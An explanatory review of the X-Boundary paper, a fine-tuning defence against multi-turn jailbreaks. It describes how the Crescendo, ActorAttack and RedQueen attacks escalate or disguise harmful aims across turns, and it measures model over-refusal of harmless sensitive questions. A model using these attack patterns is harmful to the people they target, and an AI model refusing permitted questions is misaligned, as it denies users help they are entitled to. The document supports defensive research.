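# X-Boundary: a defence against multi-turn jailbreaks that tries to limit over-refusal

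## What problem was X-Boundary built to solve?

X-Boundary is a fine-tuning method that makes large language models harder to jailbreak. A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation designed to make a model produce content it was trained to refuse. Defences against jailbreaks often cause over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Xiaoya Lu, Dongrui Liu, Yi Yu, Luxin Xu and Jing Shao, who work mainly at Shanghai AI Laboratory and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, designed X-Boundary to keep the protection while avoiding most of the over-refusal.

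Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built X-Boundary on circuit breakers, a 2024 method. They claim state-of-the-art defence and an over-refusal rate about 20 percentage points lower than that of circuit breakers. They also report almost no loss of general ability and argue mathematically that their training converges faster.

The work on X-Boundary began with multi-turn jailbreaks, and the design makes most sense in that light. The preprint, which came out on 14 February 2025 and was revised on 6 March, has "Multi-Turn Jailbreaks" in its title. The published version has "Jailbreak Attacks" instead. It appeared in November 2025 in the Findings of EMNLP, a companion volume to the main proceedings of a large conference on language processing. In the published abstract, *X-Boundary* also claims state-of-the-art defence against single-turn attacks, while the over-refusal figure stays at about 20%.

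### Harm spread over several messages

Most safety training data pairs a single question with a single answer. A multi-turn jailbreak spreads a harmful aim over several messages, each of which may look harmless, so a model that has learned to refuse openly harmful requests may never receive one.

Researchers measure jailbreaks by attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that a judge scores as having produced harmful content. The judge is usually another language model, and the measured rate depends heavily on which judge is used. *Red Queen* (Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) compared four existing judging methods with human labels on 100 attacks and found agreement ranging from 0.33 to 0.71. The paper's own judging prompt reached 0.96. Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the attack and the target model have the same names.

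Lu and colleagues test their method against three multi-turn attacks.

In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) introduced Crescendo, a multi-turn jailbreak that escalates gradually. The attacker opens with a general question related to the forbidden subject, then builds each message on the model's last reply and rewords any message the model refuses. They attribute the attack's success to language models' tendency to follow patterns and give weight to recent text, especially text they have generated themselves.

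In ActorAttack, an attacking model lists people and things connected with a harmful aim (historical figures, books, social movements), picks one, and plans a series of questions that lead from it to the aim. In *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2024) found that the attack succeeded 72.7% of the time on average across five models when the attacking model wrote all the questions in advance, guessing at the target's replies, and 81.2% when it adapted to the real replies. Llama Guard 2, a model that screens messages for harm, rated these questions as much less harmful than Crescendo's. A later version of the paper renames the attack ActorBreaker. Three of the attack's designers (Lu, Liu and Shao) went on to write X-Boundary.

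In each of RedQueen's 40 scripted scenarios, the user poses as someone trying to prevent harm, such as a police officer or a worried friend, who has learned of another person's plan and asks for help recognising it. The multi-turn versions of the scripts run from three to five turns. Jiang and colleagues combined the scripts with 1,400 harmful actions to produce 56,000 conversations.

RedQueen's results also show that more turns do not always make an attack stronger. The multi-turn scripts succeeded 82.1% of the time against GPT-4o but only 19.8% against Llama-3-8B, a small open model. When Jiang and colleagues put the same stories into a single message, the success rate against Llama-3-8B rose to 36.8%. Larger models were generally more vulnerable to the multi-turn scripts, which suggests that a model needs some ability to follow a long pretext.

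### Circuit breakers

Refusal training teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, but the model can still write the harmful answer if an attacker gets past the refusal. Adversarial training teaches the model to resist particular attacks by showing it examples of them. It tends to generalise poorly to attacks outside the training set, and it can make the model worse at ordinary work.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) intervened on the model's internal activity instead. As a model processes text, each layer computes a vector of activations, which is the model's representation of the text at that layer. Texts that the model treats as similar tend to have similar representations. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a model has to form certain representations to produce a harmful answer, whatever the prompt. If training disrupts those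 representations, the defender no longer has to foresee every prompt.

Zou and colleagues train the model on two collections of text. The first contains harmful answers, and training pushes the model's representations of them away from their original direction. The researchers found it practical to delete the requests that had led to these answers, because a model with good refusal habits would otherwise refuse and never enter the harmful state. The second collection contains ordinary conversations, borderline harmless prompts and, for models that already refuse well, examples of refusals. Training keeps the representations of this text close to where they were. After this training, a model that starts on a harmful answer tends to break down into incoherent text. In one test, the researchers gave the trained Llama-3-8B the opening words of a harmful answer, and its representations diverged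 from the original model's from the tenth layer on, before it had generated any text of its own.

Circuit breakers cut the average attack success rate (ASR) on Llama-3-8B from 38.1% to 3.8% across nine attacks and a set of plain harmful requests, although the training had not targeted any of the attacks. The ASR for prefilling, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer, fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of following instructions in conversation, barely changed, from 8.05 to 8.00. Adversarial training lowered the MT-Bench score of another small model, Mistral-7B, from 7.60 to 6.00, and attacks still succeeded 31.7% of the time. Circuit breakers reduced the ASR on Mistral-7B to 9.8% with almost no drop in its MT-Bench score.

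Zou and colleagues said explicitly that they had concentrated on single-turn conversations. The protection from circuit breakers carries over to longer conversations better against some attacks than others. It carried over fairly well against ActorAttack. Ren and colleagues found that ordinary circuit breakers cut the attack's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 78% to 28%, and that adding multi-turn conversations to the training data cut it to 16.5%. Conventional fine-tuning on the same conversations cut it only to 32%.

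Circuit breakers did much worse against Crescendo. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), which came out five months after the X-Boundary preprint, tested them with an automated attacker that had up to ten turns and ten retries per attempt. The judge scored 54.2% of its attacks on the circuit-breaker model as successful, only slightly fewer than on the original Llama model. That figure is imprecise because the automated judges did not always apply the researchers' definition of success. Still, an error large enough to make this a good result for circuit breakers seems unlikely.

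One plausible reason for the gap is that circuit breakers are trained on answers that are harmful on their own. In a gradual attack, each reply may go only slightly further than the last, so none has to look much like the training examples. The obvious fix is to add multi-turn examples, as Ren and colleagues did. But this also trains the model to react to fainter signs of harm, which are common in harmless conversations.

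### What the model stops answering

Circuit breakers already caused over-refusal before anyone added multi-turn data. In their own check, Zou and colleagues found that refusals by Llama-3-8B rose from 2.2% to 6.2% on WildChat, a collection of ordinary user chats. This is a mild test because ordinary chats seldom come near a sensitive subject. In 2024 the research group Confirm Labs tested the released model on OR-Bench-80k, a large set of harmless prompts that look harmful, and reported in *Breaking Circuit Breakers* that refusals had risen from 4% to 38.5%.

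The results of the two checks are compatible, because a defence can leave everyday use almost unaffected and still block more than a third of the harmless questions that are close to a forbidden subject. Standard capability tests will not reveal this either, since mathematics problems and general-knowledge questions rarely give a model reason to refuse. The designers of circuit breakers were aware of the issue and included XSTest, a set of prompts written to expose exaggerated refusals, in their second collection, but refusals on OR-Bench still rose.

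Lu and colleagues illustrate the dilemma with two examples about drugs. In one, a conversation drifts over several turns towards how to synthesise an illegal drug. In the other, a user asks what meth does to the body. They call the second a boundary-safe query, meaning a harmless question that mentions a sensitive subject. A worried parent might well ask it, and should get an answer. But the question shares much of its vocabulary with the first conversation, whose early turns may be just as innocent. A defence that refuses only openly harmful requests can miss an attack that never makes one, but refusing everything on the subject would block the parent's question too.

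Models can tell harmful requests from harmless ones when the wording makes the intent plain, and multi-turn attacks work by removing that cue. Jiang and colleagues asked GPT-4o what each of 100 harmful actions was and how to do it. GPT-4o refused every "how to" question and gave a definition for 96% of the "what is" questions.

Lu and colleagues argue that existing defences do not learn an exact boundary between the model's representations of harmful and boundary-safe text. These representations lie close together, so training that disrupts the harmful ones also disrupts the harmless ones nearby. X-Boundary therefore adds a training term that pushes the two groups apart while the harmful one is being erased.

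The refusal figures are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it. The earlier training sets may instead have contained too few borderline harmless questions, in which case adding more might reduce over-refusal without a new training term. Testing which explanation is right requires experiments that vary the data and the training term separately.

It also takes a good measure of over-refusal. Lu and colleagues use four sets of harmless prompts and count the share that a model refuses:

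- XSTest contains borderline prompts, written by hand, that touch on sensitive matters but have legitimate answers.
- OKTest, also handwritten, contains benign questions set in real-world situations.
- OR-Bench contains harmless queries that resemble harmful ones. Its makers generated them automatically, which is how the full collection reached 80,000.
- PHTest contains machine-generated "pseudo-harmful" prompts, which look suspicious but are safe to answer.

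Lu and colleagues' tests included a harmless question about whether there is an effective programme to teach children about the dangers of molestation. Llama-3-8B refused such questions after training with earlier defences. The word "molestation" presumably set off the refusal, but a school would have good reason to want the answer.

The four sets are not equally demanding for X-Boundary. Its boundary-safe training prompts came from the large OR-Bench collection, after overlap with the test questions was filtered out, so a low refusal rate on OR-Bench could partly reflect familiarity with that style of prompt. XSTest and OKTest are stricter tests because they were written by hand and differ more from the training prompts.

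## How does X-Boundary change a model?

X-Boundary keeps the training method of circuit breakers and adds some new data and a loss term that pushes harmful and boundary-safe representations apart. The case for that term depends on whether earlier defences leave the two groups mixed, as Lu and colleagues argue they do.

### The case for a blurred boundary

Their evidence is a set of scatter plots of Llama-3-8B-Instruct after training with each of four existing defences:

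- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to answer harmful requests with refusals.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour a refusal over a harmful answer to the same request.
- Gradient ascent reverses the usual training step on harmful answers, so that the model becomes less likely to produce them.
- Circuit breakers disrupt the representations of harmful answers.

Lu and colleagues recorded each trained model's tenth-layer representations of harmful and boundary-safe questions, together with their answers. When they plotted these representations in two dimensions, some boundary-safe points fell among the harmful ones.

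A representation in this model is a list of 4,096 numbers, so a flat plot discards most of the information. The plotting technique, t-SNE, places points so that close neighbours in the original space tend to stay close on the page, which makes it good at revealing groups. But the distances between groups on the page mean little, and the picture can change with the settings and the random starting positions. Points that overlap on the page may be easy to tell apart in the full space.

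The plots therefore make the diagnosis plausible but do not establish it. They cover one layer of one model and do not link the overlap to refusals. Lu and colleagues do not report either of two stronger tests. One would check whether the questions the model wrongly refuses are the ones whose representations lie closest to those of harmful text. The other would train a simple classifier on all 4,096 numbers in each representation to see whether the two groups are hard to separate.

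Lu and colleagues show a similar plot after X-Boundary training, with the two groups clearly separated. This is less impressive than it looks, because the training directly rewards such separation. They also do not say whether the model had seen the plotted texts during training.

### Where the training data come from

The training text falls into an erase set, a retain set and a separate set.

The erase set contains harmful requests with harmful answers. Some are the single-turn examples that Zou and colleagues used for circuit breakers. The others come from SafeMTData, a collection of 1,680 conversations in which Ren and colleagues paired questions generated by ActorAttack with refusals. Erasure requires harmful answers, so Lu and colleagues sent the harmful questions to DeepSeek's deepseek-chat model. They kept the replies judged harmful by a classifier from HarmBench, a standard test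 of whether models comply with harmful requests.

According to the appendix, they then attached these replies to "their corresponding single-turn queries". The model apparently learns from the answers produced by multi-turn attacks, but not from the conversations that led to them. This is odd for a defence against multi-turn jailbreaks, though it fits the reasoning behind circuit breakers, which target the harmful answer whatever the prompt. If the defence works on long conversations, that must be because the model represents the harmful answer similarly however the user arrived at it.

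The separate set pairs a boundary-safe question and its helpful answer with a refusal. For the boundary-safe half, Lu and colleagues sampled 500 prompts from OR-Bench-80K and had GPT-4o write the answers. For each model, they tried sizes from 0 to 500 in steps of 50 and chose the one that did best on validation data.

The retain set holds text on which the model should not change. It includes the boundary-safe questions and answers again, ordinary conversations from the public UltraChat collection, and refusals of harmful requests. The model being trained wrote these refusals itself, so they reflect how it already refuses.

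### The three losses

A loss is a number that a model is trained to reduce. X-Boundary's losses compare the model being trained with a frozen copy of the original. Below, $R_\theta(x)$ is the representation of a text $x$ in the model being trained, $R_0(x)$ is its representation in the frozen copy, and $n$ is the number of examples in a batch.

The erase loss comes from circuit breakers. For harmful requests with their answers, $x^h$, it is

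$$L_e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(R_\theta(x_i^h),\, R_0(x_i^h))\big)$$

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

Before training, the two models are identical, so the cosine and the loss are both 1. If training turns a harmful representation until its cosine is 0.8, its loss is 0.8, and training keeps turning it. The loss reaches zero when the representation is at a right angle to its original direction, and stays at zero if the cosine becomes negative. ReLU also stops a negative cosine in one example from offsetting a positive cosine in another. In a batch of two with cosines of 0.8 and −0.4, the loss is 0.4, whereas a plain average of the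 cosines would give 0.2.

The retain loss covers every text $x$ in the retain set:

$$L_r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert R_\theta(x_i) - R_0(x_i) \rVert_2$$

The double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance, which is stricter than the cosine because it depends on a vector's length as well as its direction.

The separate loss is X-Boundary's own addition:

$$L_s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(R_\theta(x_i^r),\, R_0(x_i^b))\big)$$

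Here $x^b$ is a boundary-safe question with its helpful answer, and $x^r$ is a refusal. The aim is to separate harmful text from boundary-safe text, but this formula uses a refusal in place of harmful text. Lu and colleagues expect the erase and retain losses together to move most harmful representations close to those of refusals. If that happens, pushing refusal representations away from boundary-safe ones also pushes the harmful ones away.

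The loss formulas do not guarantee that harmful representations will end up near those of refusals; that depends on how the model responds to training. The erase loss only requires harmful representations to leave their original direction, and a space of 4,096 dimensions has a vast number of directions at right angles to any given one. The retain loss keeps refusal representations in place but does not pull harmful ones towards them.

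The separate loss may reduce over-refusal even if the stand-in is imperfect. The boundary-safe representation in the formula comes from the frozen copy, so this loss can fall only if the refusal's representation moves. Moving refusals away from harmless questions on sensitive subjects could make the model less likely to refuse them. This partly conflicts with the retain loss, which holds refusals near their original position. If the representations of a refusal and a boundary-safe text start at less than a right angle to each other, the two losses cannot both reach zero, and training can only reach a compromise between them.

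Lu and colleagues measured angles between average representations in an appendix. These angles are easier to interpret than positions on a t-SNE plot. The trained representations of boundary-safe text stayed closer to the originals when the retain set included boundary-safe examples, and the separate loss kept them closer still. The angle between boundary-safe text and refusals also grew. But averages can hide the borderline cases that matter here. Lu and colleagues also did not report the angle between boundary-safe text and harmful text.

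The main text of *X-Boundary* defines $x^r$ in the loss as a refusal of a harmful request, but the refusals in the appendix plot answer boundary-safe questions. Under the main-text definition, the two halves of a pair differ in both the question and the answer, so the model could reduce the loss partly by telling the questions apart. If both halves shared the same harmless question, they would differ only in whether the answer helps or refuses. The appendix therefore gives indirect evidence about the loss as the main text defines it.

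### The training run

The total loss is a weighted sum:

$$L = c_r L_r + c_e L_e + c_s L_s$$

The weights change during training, on a schedule that Lu and colleagues took over from circuit breakers. At step $t$,

$$c_e = c_s = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{\beta}\right), \qquad c_r = \alpha\,\frac{t}{\beta}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the overall size of the weights and $\beta$ sets how quickly they shift. For Llama-3-8B, $\alpha$ is 10 and $\beta$ is 300. The erase and separate weights start at 10, and after 180 steps they have fallen to 10 × (1 − 180/300) = 4. Over the same steps the retain weight rises from 0 to 6. Training thus disrupts first and gives more weight to preservation later. The low retain weight at the start does little harm, since the model has not yet moved away from the original and there is nothing to correct.

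Lu and colleagues used different settings for the four main models. The final weights below follow from the schedule.

| Model | Boundary-safe prompts | α | β | Steps | Final erase and separate weight | Final retain weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 500 | 10 | 300 | 180 | 4 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 200 | 5 | 300 | 180 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Chat | 100 | 10 | 600 | 180 | 7 | 3 |
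| Qwen2.5-14B-Chat | 50 | 10 | 1,200 | 260 | 7.8 | 2.2 |

On the two Qwen models, the erase weight stays well above the retain weight throughout. This does not necessarily give erasure more influence, because the erase loss cannot exceed 1, while the retain loss is a distance with no upper limit.

X-Boundary uses only 100 boundary-safe prompts for Qwen2.5-7B. With a batch size of 16, a run of 180 steps draws 2,880 pairs from the separate set, so each prompt would come up about 29 times.

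Lu and colleagues trained the models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices alongside them. Their inner dimension, called the rank, was 16 for Llama and Mistral and 32 for the Qwen models. At rank 16, the additions to a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the matrix's 16.8 million. Switching the additions off restores the original model, which is convenient because X-Boundary repeatedly compares the trained model with the original.

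The erase loss uses representations from only a few layers. Lu and colleagues list layers 10, 20, 30 and 40, but the three smaller models have at most 32 layers, so the full list can apply only to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training took one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, for each of the smaller models and four for the larger Qwen model.

### When erasure produces gibberish

Like circuit breakers, X-Boundary can make a model produce gibberish instead of a clean refusal. In the notes to the *X-Boundary* code, the developers suggest a rule-based filter that detects gibberish and replaces it with a refusal.

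Lu and colleagues demonstrate this on a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. When the thinking turned towards dangerous content, it broke down into repetition. The filter, a separate program from the model, could then stop the output early and return a refusal.

A harmful representation that leads to gibberish has probably not landed where the refusals are, so refusals are at best a partial stand-in for harmful text in the separate loss. Lu and colleagues do not report how often this happens. The developers write that the filter "generally does not affect normal outputs", but they give no error rate. Code, tables and text in unusual formats would be natural tests for it.

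### Does X-Boundary train faster?

Lu and colleagues claim to have proved that X-Boundary speeds up training, and they also measured a speed-up. The proof fails, but the measurements do not depend on it.

The argument uses a quantity called k-variance. For two random samples of $k$ representations, the Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that the points in one sample must travel to land on the points in the other. The k-variance is the average Wasserstein distance over many such pairs of samples. It is small when random samples of size $k$ tend to resemble each other.

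According to Proposition 1 in *X-Boundary*, if all representations lie inside $n$ balls of radius at most $\Delta$, their m-variance is less than $48\Delta$ for every sample size $m$ up to $n/(2\Delta)^2$. Tighter clusters have a smaller $\Delta$, which reduces this upper bound. Lu and colleagues conclude that X-Boundary speeds up learning by making representations more clustered.

Even if the proposition were true, this conclusion would not follow. The proof does not show that X-Boundary makes the clusters tighter. The separate loss increases the angle between two groups, but each group could stay as spread out as before. The proof also does not connect k-variance to training speed. K-variance describes how much random samples differ from each other. Training speed is about the number of updates a model needs, which is a different kind of convergence.

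The proposition is false as stated. The proof starts from a 2019 theorem by Weed and Bach that bounds the average distance between a random sample and the full distribution. Lu and colleagues use it to show that the m-variance is at most $24\sqrt{n/m}$ when $m$ is no more than $n/(2\Delta)^2$. In the last step they replace $\sqrt{n/m}$ with $2\Delta$. That is valid only when $m$ is at least $n/(2\Delta)^2$, so both conditions hold only when $m$ equals $n/(2\Delta)^2$.

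A distribution with two equally likely points, a distance of 1 apart, confirms the error. Two balls of radius 0.001 cover the points, so $n = 2$ and $\Delta = 0.001$. The proposition should then hold for every sample size up to 500,000, including $m = 1$. If we draw one point and then another, they are the same half the time and 1 apart the other half, so the average distance is 0.5. The proposition's upper bound is 48 × 0.001 = 0.048, less than a tenth of the true value. The earlier step in the proof holds for this example, but only because its bound of about 34 is far too loose to be informative.

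This flaw is in the revised March 2025 preprint. Lu and colleagues still state in the abstract of the published *X-Boundary* that they "theoretically prove" faster convergence.

Lu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with and without X-Boundary and compared how soon the loss fell below a threshold. With X-Boundary, it did so 26.47% sooner on Llama and 18.29% sooner on Qwen. Their introduction cites the average improvement, 22%.

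Lu and colleagues counted training as converged when the loss reached 0.1 for Llama and 0.55 for Qwen. The axis of the training plot in the first version of *X-Boundary* shows that this is the erase loss. At an erase loss of 0.1, harmful representations have turned by roughly 84 degrees. At 0.55, they have turned by only about 57 degrees, well short of a right angle. A different threshold could have given a different speed-up.

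The plot covers about 100 steps, so the savings are small in absolute terms. If the percentages were calculated from whole numbers of steps, the Qwen figure matches a fall from 82 steps to 67, and the Llama figure matches a fall from either 34 to 25 or 68 to 50. Lu and colleagues do not report repeated runs, so it is hard to know how much of a difference of 9 to 18 steps is due to chance.

The three smaller models trained for 180 steps with both circuit breakers and X-Boundary, so the faster fall in the erase loss did not shorten their training. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for 260 steps with X-Boundary, compared with 360 with circuit breakers. However, each X-Boundary step takes more computation because the model also has to process the pairs in the separate set.

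## What did the authors' experiments find?

In the main experiments, X-Boundary stopped about as many multi-turn attacks as circuit breakers did, but models trained with it refused far fewer harmless questions. Lu and colleagues tested it on four small open models: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, and the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

The authors compared X-Boundary with supervised fine-tuning, DPO, gradient ascent and circuit breakers. They retrained all four on multi-turn data, so the circuit breakers tested are not the ones that Zou and colleagues released. They report no gradient ascent results for the 14-billion-parameter model.

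Lu and colleagues tested each trained model against the ActorAttack, RedQueen and Crescendo attacks. They used the HarmBench classifier to judge the first two. For Crescendo, they used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the attacker and GPT-4o as the judge. They measured over-refusal on XSTest, OKTest, OR-Bench and PHTest, and general ability on MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

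In the table, "vanilla" means the model before any of these defences. The middle columns give attack success rates, and the last column is a plain average over the four over-refusal sets.

| Model | Defence | ActorAttack | RedQueen | Crescendo | Mean over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Vanilla | 58.5% | 25.0% | 34% | 9.4% |
| | Circuit breakers | 16.5% | 0.5% | 10% | 34.8% |
| | X-Boundary | 16.5% | 1.0% | 10% | 14.8% |
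| Qwen2.5-7B | Vanilla | 76.0% | 39.5% | 62% | 8.2% |
| | Circuit breakers | 15.5% | 5.5% | 12% | 31.1% |
| | X-Boundary | 17.5% | 7.5% | 16% | 11.9% |
| Mistral-7B | Vanilla | 70.0% | 49.5% | 40% | 12.1% |
| | Circuit breakers | 15.0% | 11.5% | 12% | 45.6% |
| | X-Boundary | 16.0% | 13.5% | 14% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Vanilla | 71.5% | 63.5% | 36% | 4.8% |
| | Circuit breakers | 23.5% | 4.5% | 8% | 47.8% |
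| | X-Boundary | 25.0% | 5.0% | 12% | 7.8% |

### Similar protection, fewer refusals

Lu and colleagues claim that X-Boundary reduces over-refusal by 20 percentage points. This matches their result on Llama-3-8B, where the over-refusal rate was 34.8% with circuit breakers and 14.8% with X-Boundary, a reduction of more than half. The gap between the two methods was 19 points on Qwen2.5-7B, 26 on Mistral and 40 on Qwen2.5-14B.

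The 40-point figure needs some caution. For that model, *X-Boundary* reports the same refusal rates for circuit breakers and supervised fine-tuning on XSTest (43.6%) and OKTest (51.33%), which looks like a copying error. But leaving out those two sets hardly changes the result, because the average gap on OR-Bench and PHTest is 42 points.

X-Boundary still makes models refuse more harmless prompts, by 3 to 8 percentage points on average. The largest increase was on PHTest, where Llama-3-8B's refusal rate more than doubled, from 13.67% to 28.67%. The same model's refusal rate on OR-Bench stayed at 8%, and Qwen2.5-7B refused slightly fewer OKTest questions than it did without X-Boundary.

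"State-of-the-art" slightly overstates the protection. In the table's twelve comparisons with circuit breakers, X-Boundary ties twice and does worse ten times, by 0.5 to 4 points. Any one of these differences could easily be chance, but ten in the same direction suggest that X-Boundary protects slightly less well, by about 1.6 points on average. For most uses, that would be a good trade for less over-refusal.

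None of the other three defences combined resistance to attacks with low over-refusal as well as X-Boundary did. Supervised fine-tuning made the models refuse between 37% and 47% of harmless prompts on average. Gradient ascent kept over-refusal on Llama-3-8B to 18.6%, but ActorAttack still succeeded 38.5% of the time. On Qwen2.5-7B, it raised over-refusal to 70%. DPO matched X-Boundary's low over-refusal rate on Qwen2.5-14B, but ActorAttack succeeded 54.5% of the time.

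Lu and colleagues argue that a low ASR means little when over-refusal is this high, since a model that refuses everything cannot be jailbroken. One OR-Bench question asks how to understand the anti-counterfeiting measures in money "without engaging in any illicit activities". Llama-3-8B refused to answer it after training with any of the four rival defences, but after training with X-Boundary it gave suggestions that included visiting a currency museum.

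X-Boundary barely changed the models' general ability. The largest fall on any of the three tests was 0.61 points, which is one HumanEval problem out of 164. Circuit breakers did only slightly worse, with a largest fall of two HumanEval problems. Supervised fine-tuning did clearly worse, cutting Mistral's HumanEval score from 34.8% to 27.4%.

Stopping training early could also reduce over-refusal, so comparing only the finished models might be unfair to the other defences. Lu and colleagues therefore tested Llama-3-8B every 100 training steps. With more training, the attack success rate fell and over-refusal rose, and X-Boundary had the best combination of the two. However, circuit breakers and X-Boundary trained for only 180 steps on this model, so testing every 100 steps can show very little about how either changed during training.

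### Which ingredients did the work?

X-Boundary trains on boundary-safe examples that the circuit-breaker models were not trained on, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the separate loss. An ablation, which removes one ingredient of a method to measure what it contributes, can separate their effects. Lu and colleagues ran ablations on three models, starting with circuit breakers and single-turn harmful answers, then adding the multi-turn data, the boundary-safe examples and the separate loss, in that order.

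Each cell below gives ActorAttack's success rate, then mean over-refusal.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 58.5% / 9.4% | 76.0% / 8.2% | 70.0% / 12.1% |
| Single-turn data | 36.5% / 17.1% | 63.0% / 12.4% | 46.0% / 24.5% |
| + multi-turn data | 16.5% / 34.8% | 15.5% / 31.0% | 15.0% / 45.6% |
| + boundary-safe data | 15.0% / 19.8% | 15.5% / 19.4% | 13.5% / 28.2% |
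| + separate loss | 16.5% / 14.8% | 17.5% / 11.9% | 16.0% / 19.8% |

(Circuit breakers on Qwen2.5-7B have a mean of 31.0% here and 31.1% in the first table because the paper gives two slightly different XSTest scores.)

The multi-turn data helped most against ActorAttack, the attack used to generate it. On Qwen2.5-7B, adding this data cut the attack's success rate from 63% to 15.5%. On Llama-3-8B, single-turn data had already produced about half of the fall. Single-turn data accounted for even more of the fall in the success rates of the other two attacks, RedQueen and Crescendo, at between 57% and 82%. Against RedQueen on Llama-3-8B, it cut the rate from 25% to 5%, and the multi-turn data then lowered it to 0.5%. So training on harmful answers to single questions protects fairly well against multi-turn attacks, as one would expect from the reasoning behind circuit breakers.

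The multi-turn data also caused most of the over-refusal, adding 18 to 21 points. Adding boundary-safe examples then cut it by 12 to 17 points, and the separate loss cut it by another 5 to 8. About three-quarters of the headline improvement on Llama-3-8B came from extra training data, which anyone could add to ordinary circuit breakers. The earlier training sets contained too few borderline harmless questions, which explains more of the over-refusal than the missing loss term does.

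The separate loss looks more useful on the handwritten tests than on the machine-generated ones. Adding boundary-safe prompts, which came from OR-Bench, cut refusals on the machine-generated OR-Bench and PHTest by an average of 23.5 points across the three models, and the separate loss cut them by a further 6. On the handwritten XSTest and OKTest, the prompts cut refusals by only 6 points and the separate loss cut them by another 8. On Qwen2.5-7B, the extra data left average refusals on the handwritten sets unchanged, while the separate loss cut them by almost 10 points. This is the best evidence in the paper that the new loss term contributes something that similar training data cannot.

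This evidence still comes from single training runs. Lu and colleagues chose the number of boundary-safe prompts separately for each model, but do not say whether they chose it again for the version without the separate loss. If they did not, that version may have performed worse than it could have, because the number suited the full method.

The separate loss raised ActorAttack's success rate on all three models by 1.5 to 2.5 points. But on Mistral, adding boundary-safe data raised RedQueen's success rate from 11.5% to 30%, and the separate loss brought it back down to 13.5%. In RedQueen, the user poses as someone trying to prevent harm, so training on harmless sensitive questions may have made Mistral more willing to help. The separate loss may then have helped Mistral distinguish those questions from RedQueen's. But nothing similar happened on Llama-3-8B or Qwen2.5-7B, and an unlucky training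 run would also explain the jump.

*X-Boundary* claims more for the separate loss in an appendix than its ablations support. Lu and colleagues varied the number of boundary-safe examples and found that with 500 examples and no separate loss, the attack success rate "hardly decreases". They conclude that changing the amount of data cannot balance protection and over-refusal. Yet Llama-3-8B, the model for which they chose 500 examples, had an ActorAttack success rate of only 15% without the separate loss.

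The two results probably come from different models. In the first version of *X-Boundary*, the plot's ASR axis runs to 80%, well above the 58.5% of vanilla Llama-3-8B. The over-refusal axes stop at 40% and 45%, too low for Llama-3-8B or Mistral, which both refused at least half of the PHTest prompts without boundary-safe data. Qwen2.5-7B fits both ranges, with a vanilla ActorAttack ASR of 76% and a PHTest refusal rate of 43.67%. If so, 500 boundary-safe examples ruin one model's protection but don't harm another's. The separate loss would then be useful for making the method less sensitive to the amount of data, but not always necessary.

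Even with the separate loss, more boundary-safe data tended to raise the attack success rate, though the plot's axis stops at 35%. This may be why X-Boundary uses only 100 boundary-safe prompts on Qwen2.5-7B.

### Reasoning models

X-Boundary's advantage was different on the two small reasoning models that Lu and colleagues tested, where it gave much better protection than circuit breakers. The company DeepSeek had trained these models, one based on Llama and one on Qwen, on the outputs of its reasoning model R1.

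On the Llama-based model, X-Boundary cut ActorAttack's success rate from 83.5% to 34% and RedQueen's from 58.5% to 27%. Circuit breakers reduced them only to 77.5% and 55%. The vanilla model complied with 55% of plain harmful requests from HarmBench, the circuit-breaker model with 53% and the X-Boundary model with 13%. On the Qwen-based model, ActorAttack's success rate fell from 79% to 43.5% with X-Boundary and to 54% with circuit breakers. With X-Boundary, ActorAttack still succeeded more than a third of the time on both models, roughly twice as often as on Llama-3-8B.

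Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may organise their representations differently, and that X-Boundary works better on them because it makes training easier. The claim about easier training relies on the faulty proof. It also fits poorly with the ablations, in which the separate loss never lowered ActorAttack's success rate. X-Boundary and circuit breakers use the same erase loss, so it is odd that X-Boundary worked while circuit breakers hardly changed the model. Poorly chosen settings for circuit breakers could explain this, and that is hard to rule out because the appendix gives training settings only for the four main models.

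The attack success rates may be too low. According to the notes to the *X-Boundary* code, the developers limited the R1-based models to 2,048 new tokens (word fragments) under multi-turn attacks, compared with 8,192 in the single-turn and over-refusal tests. A model that was still thinking when it reached the limit would not have given its answer, so some attacks may have failed only because the output was cut off. If every defence had the same limit, it should affect the comparison between them less.

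The over-refusal results for these models contain a likely error. The March preprint lists refusal rates for X-Boundary of 2.4%, 3%, 7.33% and 12% on the four tests for the Llama-based model, and the same four rates for the Qwen-based one, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. A copying mistake is a plausible cause, because the preprint also swaps the scores of two rival defences on two reasoning tests from one table to another. If one row is a copy, X-Boundary's over-refusal on one of the two models is unknown. The rates are low either way, averaging about 6% compared with 2% for the vanilla models.

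Lu and colleagues tested reasoning on AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and LiveCodeBench (programming). With X-Boundary, accuracy fell by no more than 0.14 points on any of them. But AIME has only 30 problems, so an unchanged score there is weak evidence that reasoning was unaffected.

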